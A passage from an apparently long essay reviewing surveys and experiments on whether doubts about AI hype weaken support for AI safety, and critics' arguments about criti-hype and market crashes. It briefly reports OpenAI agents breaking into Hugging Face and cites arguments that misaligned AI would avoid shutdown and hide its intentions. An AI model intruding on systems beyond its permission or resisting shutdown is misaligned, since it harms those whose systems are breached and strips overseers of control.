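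### Experts who thought AGI was distant

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts about both beliefs. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. That is a high bar, so some respondents who thought AGI was distant may still have expected AI to match most people at ordinary work much sooner.

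The table gives the share who agreed with four of the statements, and the average rating in each professional group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
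| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Field describes the belief that AGI is too distant to worry about as "highly correlated with other beliefs". The group averages are only loosely consistent with a link between that belief and the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers rejected both statements, and academics were close to neutral on both. But people in industry were less likely than academics to call AGI too distant to worry about and more likely to call the risks overstated.

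The belief that the risks are overstated correlated more strongly with two other beliefs, that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. The statement about how far away AGI is does not appear among the five that Field lists as most strongly correlated. These experts' doubts about the danger therefore seem to have depended more on how controllable they expected AI to be than on when they expected AGI to arrive. If so, a capability plateau might change few of their minds.

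Many respondents must have had doubts about AGI and still wanted researchers to be concerned about its risks. The 42% who thought AGI too distant and the 77% who wanted researchers to be concerned add up to 119%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements, or nearly half of those who thought AGI too distant. By the same arithmetic, at least 20% thought the risks overstated but still wanted researchers to be concerned about them. The minimum overlap is largest for doubts about current technology, at half of all respondents, because 73% disagreed or were neutral when asked whether existing methods can produce AGI.

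The same people probably answered both questions, because Field presented the nine statements together, but some people skipped questions. The percentages Field gives for respondents' careers fit a total of 86 people rather than 111. That would mean about 14 came from industry and only seven or eight were safety researchers, so the averages for those two groups are rough.

A bigger problem is that respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and people who fill in questionnaires tend to agree with whatever a statement says. This habit alone could make someone endorse two statements that seem to conflict. But the two views can also be consistent, since AI could cause a catastrophe without being AGI. One respondent wrote that neural networks could never produce AGI, then warned that people could use them for unsuitable tasks, such as controlling a vehicle directly. David Parnas took much the same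 position on missile defence in 1985.

### The AAAI survey

AAAI (2025), the society that held the 1984 panel on an AI winter, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds were academics. Of those who answered the questions on AGI, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it, according to *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* in The Decoder. Respondents had mixed views on caution. While 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies developed, 70% opposed halting AGI research until safety mechanisms were in place. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly.

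If the same people answered all these questions, at least 58% both doubted scaling and wanted public control of AGI, and at least 46% both doubted scaling and opposed a halt. So doubting the technology was compatible with supporting some restrictions and rejecting the strictest one. Someone who thinks current methods will never reach AGI has little reason to stop research on them, so opposition to a halt may partly reflect scepticism about the hype.

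AAAI let respondents choose which of the report's 17 themes to answer questions on, and this limits what the survey can show. Only 36%, about 170 people, answered the questions for *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter on hype. Of these, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's abilities matches reality, and 74% said that hype was driving the direction of AI research. In the chapter on ethics and safety, 58% named a lack of resources for AI ethics research as a pressing problem, and 61% favoured regulation as a way to make AI safer. Probably about 160 people answered that chapter's questions, since most of its percentages fit that total.

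The people who answered about hype may be largely different from those who answered about safety, so the two groups might not overlap at all. The result on resources comes closest to measuring support for safety investment, but some of these respondents presumably work on AI ethics and would benefit from more funding for it.

Both expert surveys also predate the advances of 2026. An expert who doubted current methods in 2024 may have since changed their mind about AGI, the danger, or both. Neither survey followed the same people over time, so neither can show whether the two beliefs change together.

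### Optimists, sceptics and the worried in Sweden

Members of the public are less likely than experts to have a settled view of AGI, but researchers can sample them more fairly. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports on a survey run between June and October 2024, which 1,026 of 4,046 randomly sampled Swedish adults completed. Only 28% thought AI would lead to machines that could do every type of job as well as people, and most of them expected this to take more than 20 years. But 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, so some must have expected this without expecting AI to match people at every job, perhaps because they doubted that robots would master manual work.

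The researchers used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. It produced three groups:

| Share who expected AI to bring | Optimists (47%) | Ambivalents (42%) | Sceptics (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Much better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| A major rise in unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Major harm to democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |
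| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 11% | 65% | about 10% |

The last figure for the sceptics is a rough estimate calculated from the overall result and the group sizes. It suggests that the sceptics were about as unworried as the optimists.

The sceptics fit the hypothesis that people who expect little from AI also see little to fear. But they were only a ninth of the sample, and most of the people who were unworried about losing control were optimists. If AI disappointed the public, some optimists might become sceptics, but their concern about superintelligence would hardly change because it was already low. A change among the ambivalents, who expected AI to be powerful and mostly harmful, would matter more for safety, but the survey cannot show whether disappointment would reassure them. Fors Connolly and colleagues also did not ask which policies people supported, so the ambivalents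 may have feared AI without wanting more spending on safety.

### American polls on a bubble

YouGov (2026) polled Americans for The Economist on 13–16 February 2026 and found that 54% thought companies were investing too much in AI, 22% the right amount and 4% too little.

This question is an imperfect measure of belief in a bubble. A person might say companies invest too much in AI because they expect investors to lose money, or because they dislike AI itself. Other answers in the poll suggest that dislike was common. Some 58% had little or no trust in AI, and 45% expected its effect on the economy to be mostly negative, while 16% expected it to be mostly positive.

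Americans also did not seem to expect AI capabilities to plateau. In a survey that began the day after YouGov's ended, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Many people evidently thought both that companies were spending too much on AI and that the technology was moving too fast.

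The news platform Haystack News asked more directly about an AI bubble, but its poll is weaker. Wilkins (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble*, reports that 55% of more than 4,100 respondents were "very concerned" about one and another 14.5% were somewhat concerned. Wilkins does not explain how the platform found its respondents. If they were visitors who chose to vote, the result is weak evidence about Americans in general, despite the large sample.

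Support for strict safety measures was also high in earlier surveys. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a study of US opinion up to 2023, found 63% in favour of banning AI that is smarter than humans. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 survey in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence the following year. These questions didn't ask respondents to give anything up, but a legislator or donor who funds AI safety has to take the money from something else.

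The published results of these polls do not show whether people who expect an AI crash are less likely to support safety spending. A pollster could easily check by asking the same people whether AI companies are overvalued, whether AI progress will slow and whether the government should spend more on AI safety. If those who expected a crash wanted less safety spending than others with the same politics and trust in technology, that would be some evidence that expecting a downturn weakens support.

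### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys repeated over time come closer to showing what changes opinion. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 about a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be good fell from 37% to 22%, while the share who expected it to be bad rose from 35% to 55%.

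The officials became more worried about AI and more willing to regulate it just after it had impressed people, whereas in a trough it would have disappointed them. Disappointment might have the opposite effect, but officials who have come to support regulation might not drop it when progress slows, because by then they may have read about deepfakes or heard from constituents who lost their jobs. Hatz and colleagues also caution that other events in the same year may have contributed to the change. Most of the officials (57%) thought it unlikely that they would make decisions about AI in the next few years, so many of them may not have had to act on their opinions.

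### Telling people when AI will arrive

The experiment that came closest to testing the effect of timelines was about jobs. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and each group was given a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

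People who read a forecast of "2060" did not want fewer precautions than people who read "2026", which suggests that long timelines do not weaken support for them. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase support for limiting automation, retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income. Reading any forecast raised concern about unemployment somewhat, compared with reading none, but did not change policy preferences. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, of the individual forecasts, only the 2060 one significantly increased worry about job loss. The researchers, Menon and Zhang, suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable.

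That explanation points to a weakness in the experiment, which is that the forecasts barely changed people's expectations of when automation would happen. The experiment therefore cannot show much about the effects of those expectations. An American who dismissed the 2026 forecast would answer the policy questions much like one who had never read it. Years of disappointing products, or a product that took over someone's own tasks, might change expectations more, because they would be harder to ignore than a paragraph in a survey.

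The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size would usually detect a difference of eight percentage points in a yes-or-no answer, but would often miss one of three or four points. The policies were also mostly remedies for unemployment. Participants did rate one kind of funding, for AI research in general, but a person can want more of that without wanting any of it to go to safety.

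An earlier experiment did make people expect less from technology. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed people in the United States and Germany, most of whom saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment. The researchers gave a randomly selected group scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect jobs. The findings reduced the group's concern, though the effect depended on what people had believed beforehand.

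This experiment comes closer than the others on AI and automation to telling people that AI is overhyped, and it supports the view that such a message makes them worry less. But the worry was about work, where a more modest technology clearly does less damage. The same message might affect people differently if they mainly fear that companies will put unreliable software in charge of weapons or hospitals. The first version of the paper is also from July 2022, before ChatGPT, when most people had little direct experience of advanced AI.

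Field tried a similar approach with experts, who each read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings: an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on machines that pursue the wrong goals; an older essay by Bill Joy that dealt largely with other technologies; and a vivid scenario of rapid progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. The warnings had no statistically significant effect on the experts' beliefs. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

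Some of the experts' comments suggest why they were unmoved. One objected that the text extrapolated from a trend and ignored the possibility of a plateau "that might inhibit or completely stop progress". For this reader, expecting a plateau was a reason to reject the warning. The first hypothesis depends on people reasoning this way, though one comment cannot show how common it is.

### Stories of extinction and concern about present harms

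Critics often say that warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If so, different kinds of safety work would compete for support, and a fall in fear of extinction might free attention for present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They ran the first on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans.

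In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening sentences about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

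The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with those who read none. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Belief | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
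| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms are likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only result supporting the idea that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms was a lower rating of those harms' impact in the May experiment. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

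This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about present harms. It is weaker evidence about competition for money or legislators' time, because a parliamentary committee cannot spend the same month on both extinction and biased hiring software, whereas a survey respondent can raise both ratings at once. In some of the experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also measured willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI and support for AI policies, but in the article they analyse only the beliefs about capability, likelihood and impact.

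The experiments also do not show what happens when fear of AI falls. People distinguished the two kinds of risk, so someone who stopped believing in superintelligence could still worry about misinformation. That worry would help sustain support for rules on existing products during a capability plateau, but would do little to sustain support for research on controlling systems that the person no longer expected anyone to build.

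### Messages that campaigners tested

Advocates who want public support for AI safety have drawn practical conclusions from results like these. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which warnings would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers already believed that mobilising people was necessary, and they worked for campaigning and policy organisations, including the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI.

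The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, so each person saw a typical message about three times, alongside different other messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, with inequality and mental health lower. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

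This method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important. But it measures only the messages' relative appeal, not how many people each would persuade. There was no control group that saw no messages, and nobody had to sign anything. Even people who care about an issue may not act on it. In the campaigners' own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the issue with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

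The ranking might also have been different a year later. In October 2025, the disappointment with GPT-5 was recent, the break-in at Hugging Face was nine months away, and Jacob Coxon had not yet resigned from Anthropic.

If the ranking still holds, campaigners could maintain public support for AI safety during a capability plateau by talking about harms that do not depend on further progress. A parent who worries about a chatbot's influence on a teenager will still worry if the next model is disappointing. Trippenbach and colleagues expect this kind of concern to create demand for rules that also reduce larger risks. They did not test whether it does, and the narrow reaction to Meta's chatbot scandal is a reason to doubt it.

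### What false alarms do to trust

People who predict that an AI crash would discredit safety advocates are assuming a false-alarm effect, in which people trust warnings less after earlier ones prove wrong. The best evidence on this effect comes from weather forecasting, because forecasters issue thousands of warnings and can check each one. In the United States, about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms.

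Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that similar tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate (a typical difference between areas) was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people were ignoring warnings, but did not observe this directly. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that they could not fully account for.

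Later surveys examined trust and behaviour more directly, and their results conflict. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. People's impressions of the warnings' accuracy partly reflected the actual record. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 people and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, even though people's estimates of the false-alarm rate had little relation to the actual rate. But Lim and colleagues (2019) found, in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely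 to say they would shelter.

An experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) may help reconcile these findings. Participants acted as officials who decided each night whether to salt the roads against ice, and the advice they received was sometimes a false alarm. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Telling participants the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

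These studies suggest that false alarms can reduce trust, but that people tolerate many before they stop responding. No single figure for the loss of trust holds across the studies. The last experiment also suggests that people who warn about AI can avoid raising false alarms by giving probabilities. A forecast of a 20% chance of AGI by a certain year is not a false alarm if the year passes without it, as an announcement that AGI will arrive by then would be.

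The false-alarm effect could be stronger for AI than for tornadoes. People in Oklahoma have seen what a tornado does, so a false alarm does not make them doubt that tornadoes exist. Nobody has seen people lose control of a superintelligent system, so a missed forecast could make the danger seem imaginary, as it did for David Sacks after GPT-5. AI warnings also come from many people with different views, and an audience may blame all of them for one person's bad prediction.

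Other differences could weaken the effect. Many AI warnings give no date, so they seldom fail on a particular day, unlike tornado warnings, which give a place and an hour. Near misses are a further complication, because Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people become more complacent after a narrow escape they see as a disaster that did not happen, but more cautious after one they see as a disaster that almost happened. The break-in at Hugging Face could have been seen either way, but many members of Congress seem to have treated it as a disaster that almost happened.

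*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* found that Americans surveyed in 2023 gave a median forecast of two years until AGI. AGI did not arrive in 2025, and the year became known instead for GPT-5's disappointing launch. Yet in early 2026, majorities of Americans still thought AI was advancing too quickly. The missed date did not visibly make the public indifferent, though the surveys used different questions and samples, and many people have probably forgotten any forecast they gave.

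### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly varied people's belief that AI is overhyped and then measured their support for safety funding. Existing experiments changed other beliefs or measured other outcomes, mostly worry about jobs.

A researcher could fill much of this gap with familiar methods. One group would read an article arguing that AI shares are overpriced, a second would read one arguing that AI progress is about to slow, and a third would read about something unrelated. The first two groups must be separate because their articles may have opposite effects. All three groups would then divide a small sum of real money between an AI safety charity and charities working on other problems, so that giving more to one cause would leave less for the others, as it does for a donor or a government. The researcher would also have to check that the articles had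 changed what people expected, and ask again some weeks later in case the change had worn off.

The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group, or about 4,700 in total, to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points in the share of people who give anything to safety. Hoes and Gilardi recruited slightly more people than that for their June 2024 experiment alone.

Even a clear result would apply mainly to the general public, who vote but provide little of the funding for AI safety. There are too few grantmakers for such an experiment, but researchers could ask them each year how likely they think a market correction or a capability plateau is, and compare their answers with the grants they later approve.

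## Whether doubting the hype and fearing the risk conflict

Many people say in surveys both that AI is overhyped and that it is dangerous. Whether those answers conflict depends on what exactly people doubt, which surveys rarely cover. Writers who suspect AI's promoters of exaggerating draw very different conclusions. Some see warnings of catastrophe as part of the exaggeration, while others fear that a disappointed public will neglect safety. Others see the exaggeration as a reason to regulate, or hope for a crash because it would weaken AI companies.

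### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology in society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who warns that a product will take over the world has accepted the seller's claims about what it can do, and spreads them to people who would have distrusted an advertisement. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* also applies the idea to warnings about social media and genetics.

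The British writer Richard Seymour took up the term in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger meant what they wrote, but he argues that such warnings make AI companies' work seem supremely important and worth enormous investment. They also give conscientious people a reason to build the technology before someone worse does. There is some historical support for this, because fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind.

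Seymour also thinks the warnings rest on a confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have argued that an AI with the wrong goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, gather resources and hide its intentions. Seymour replies that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does. Researchers may say it has a goal because that helps them predict its output, but this only describes a regularity in the output, and a description cannot cause the model to form further goals.

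An AI system's lack of real goals is not very reassuring, because a system can do harm without wanting to. A thermostat wired backwards will overheat a house, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they wanted anything. Seymour's point is still a reason not to assume that a pattern seen in tests will turn into self-preservation elsewhere. Researchers have to look for that behaviour rather than deduce it, which is a reason to do more testing.

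Two other critics put more weight on the companies' motives. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argues that stories of rogue agents win press coverage and impress investors, and that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, Roger McNamee (2026), a former investor in Google and Facebook, says he thinks the industry talked about extinction to make AI seem inevitable and to avoid blame for the harm it does.

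McNamee still wants companies held to account. He says the Hugging Face break-in violated anti-hacking laws and was at the very least negligent, and he suggests that chatbots linked to suicides fail to meet consumer safety standards. His doubts are more persuasive on money than on technology. He reasonably asks where to find business customers who pay more for AI than it costs to supply. But he also writes that the promised benefits of larger models have yet to appear, even though news had broken a month earlier that AI had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

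### Whether a motive makes a warning false

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, agrees with much of the criti-hype argument but gives the simplest reply to it. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he writes that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, because the risks can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar share listing.

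A sales motive can make a company's warning about AI worthless as evidence of danger, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is catastrophically dangerous. They believe a company would warn the public 90% of the time if it were, and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings help sales. Hearing the warning should raise their estimate to about 14%. If they instead believe the company would issue the warning equally often in both cases, their estimate should stay at 10%.

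The exception would be if companies warned more when the danger wasn't real. One reason to suspect this is that, according to Serazio, the sales pitch has become more frenzied as the economics of AI have become more precarious. A company with a weak product might need talk of the apocalypse more than one with a strong product. But investors did not visibly rush to buy after the warnings of September 2026, so if the warnings were meant to attract investment, they did not work very well.

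One way around the problem is to listen to people who have no AI to sell. Leigh Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, cites independent academics, the UK's AI Security Institute and the governor of the Bank of England. Phillips admits that earlier predictions of doom failed, including fears that a particle collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. But he writes that the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" was never that wolves do not exist. The people he cites support a weaker claim than Coxon's. The governor was worried about banks, and Phillips says that people can take the dangers of advanced AI seriously without finding extinction especially plausible. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* likewise leaves the question of extinction open and objects to private companies having so much power over the future.

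Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting people with a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads them to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign of such distraction in individuals. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, once accepted the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He considered coalitions as well as individuals, and noted that campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 order on AI, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

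### How a crash could lead to neglect

Benjamin Todd believes AI is dangerous and worries about other people's doubts about AI. In his 2024 post on a possible fall in AI shares, he pointed out that Nvidia's share price had more than halved in 2018, 2020 and 2022. He used option prices to estimate the chance of another such fall within a year at about 15%, though a reader who used a different measure got about 5%. Todd thought a sell-off might start if AI revenue failed to double in a year, even if the technology kept improving.

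Todd expected a crash to harm safety work in three ways. Donors would have less money. The public might label people who had warned about AI as alarmists who had fallen for another bubble. And new policies would be harder to pass for some years, because the issue would seem less urgent. These problems could also make one another worse, since cancelled projects and hostile press coverage would lower morale, and low morale would lead to quarrels that attracted more hostile coverage.

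He did not think this reaction would be rational. A 50% fall in share prices might lengthen his timelines by a couple of years, which is no reason to abandon the problem. His prediction is about how people behave, so it can be checked against what they do if prices fall.

The prediction about money is the best supported, because Open Philanthropy raised its standards after its capital shrank in 2022. The prediction about reputations has some support, since David Sacks mocked "Doomer narratives" within two days of GPT-5's launch. The prediction that urgency would fade for years has the weakest support, because California passed SB 53 soon after that launch and members of Congress were alarmed about AI again 13 months later. But GPT-5 disappointed people without causing a crash, and a real crash could have a longer effect.

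A crash would give critics a much better case that the warnings were a false alarm if AI progress also seemed to be stalling. That case is hard to make when share prices fall while models are solving famous problems, as in late 2026. One forum writer who worried about another AI winter imagined critics saying that experts had promised AGI by 2030 and delivered "slightly better chatbots". The same writer doubted that safety advocates could use the extra time well if they had lost their credibility.

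Todd advised saying in advance that a crash is possible, and being careful about promoting AI's short-term abilities, since promoting them makes the case for safety seem to depend on them. Some of the strongest critics of AI hype want the same restraint.

### Doubt as a reason to regulate

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues that people who warned of imminent AGI helped create the danger they feared. He thinks their predictions gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the models were critical to the nation's survival. When Amodei refused to let the US government use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones without human supervision, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus calls weak. As a result, he writes,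 governments have begun using unreliable technology in war, where its mistakes could escalate a conflict.

He concludes that society should work much harder on AI safety, and that even 10 or 20 years would not be much time. David Parnas made a similar argument about missile defence in 1985. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic extends Marcus's point to medicine and argues that exaggeration also makes people who do not know the technology more likely to accept wrong answers.

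Marcus is less convincing about who caused the problem. He says that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype", but offers no direct evidence that safety advocates influenced Hegseth more than the companies' own marketing or the models' performance did. Some of Marcus's technical claims are also out of date. In the summer of 2025 he saw no evidence that AI could outdo human scientists except at menial work, which is hard to reconcile with AI's recent results in mathematics. But a model could be brilliant at proofs and still unsafe at battlefield judgements, because nobody can check those judgements the way a computer can check a proof.

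People who doubt the hype may also think they have less to lose from regulation. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport points out that many of the most impressive AI systems, including those that study proteins or drive cars, have little to do with large language models. Slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore leave most of what he values in AI untouched. Someone who expects language models to cure diseases has more to lose from a pause and may oppose one even if they see more danger than he does.

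Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a more moderate position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They still want institutions reformed, and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

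In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This is the criti-hype argument in reverse, and it has the same weakness, since a comforting view can be correct. A better objection is that some harms can occur before organisations change. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to break in. Slow adoption limits how soon AI can replace accountants, but it protects much less against attacks. Resilience would help with attacks, so this objection strengthens the case for resilience, though it makes slow adoption less reassuring.

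### Waiting for companies to weaken

Remmelt Ellen, who works with campaigners against AI companies, accepts much of Todd's prediction but draws the opposite lesson. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), Ellen expects that after a crash people will ridicule anyone who talks about the risks of powerful AI. But Ellen also expects the companies to be short of money and distracted, journalists to turn against them, and the public to be angry about the waste. Ellen thinks that would be the best time to restrict the companies.

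The restrictions would not have to mention AGI. Another forum post making the same case lists limits on computing power, bans on data scraping, worker protections and liability for faulty products. According to the post, rules aimed specifically at AGI would be harder to pass, but artists, environmentalists, whistleblowers and opponents of deepfakes would probably support the rest. Ellen doubts that the AI safety community could lead such a coalition, because it is insular, has worked closely with the companies and has little experience of civil disobedience. The post proposes funding a separate movement.

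Ellen's views show that someone can doubt the hype and still fear the risk. In one forum comment, Ellen put the chance of a large fall in AI investment within five years at over 80%, but also thought that within 20 years technology companies could set the world on a path to total extinction.

Readers raised several objections:

- One pointed out that AI companies can quickly cut what they spend on training, while the data centres they rent are already built. A slump would make computing power cheap, so cloud companies would suffer more than AI developers.
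- Another expected larger companies to buy the failing ones, and people to go on using AI. The only outrage would come from investors, who are used to losing money. This reader put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%.
- A third noted that Google has enormous reserves, and that Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic.

Ellen agreed that cheap computing power was a problem and also worried that researchers who no longer had to release products could spend the slump inventing more efficient kinds of AI. A market correction might then do little to delay dangerous systems, and the next ones could need less money to build. Ellen also replied that investors' confidence depends on a shared story, so the failure of one leading company could bring down others.

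Ellen thought the bubble would most likely burst by 2027, and bet on it. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025) set out the terms that May. Ellen would receive $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026 and pay $5,000 if it did not. A crash meant that two of three revenues fell below a threshold: $1.6 billion a year for OpenAI, $400 million a year for Anthropic, and $8.5 billion a quarter for Nvidia's data-centre business. By early 2026, according to a comment on the post, OpenAI had probably taken in $3.3 billion in two months and Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year. Abramovitch asked to be paid. The fall in share prices that autumn would not have helped Ellen, because the bet was about revenue.

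Losing the bet is little evidence of whether a crash would help. The closest precedent, the collapse of FTX, led to about two years of tougher enforcement, but it involved fraud and identifiable victims. Regulators would have fewer grounds to act against an AI company that merely ran out of money, and ministers worried about jobs or competition with China might prefer to rescue it.

Ellen considered preparing for a "warning shot" instead, meaning an accident that frightens people into acting, but thought this riskier because nobody can predict the date, the models would already be dangerous by then, and the industry might still win support for supposedly safer versions. The Hugging Face break-in has since been a partial test. It drew attention to loss of control, but Congress had passed no major law months later, which supports Ellen's doubt that a frightening incident is enough.

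The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow has a different reason for wanting the bubble to burst. He thinks the damage will be greater the longer it lasts. In an interview with Salon (2026), he hoped better-informed critics could attack the bubble directly. His argument is about the economy, and someone could accept it without expecting a crash to make AI any safer.

### What a 10% chance would justify

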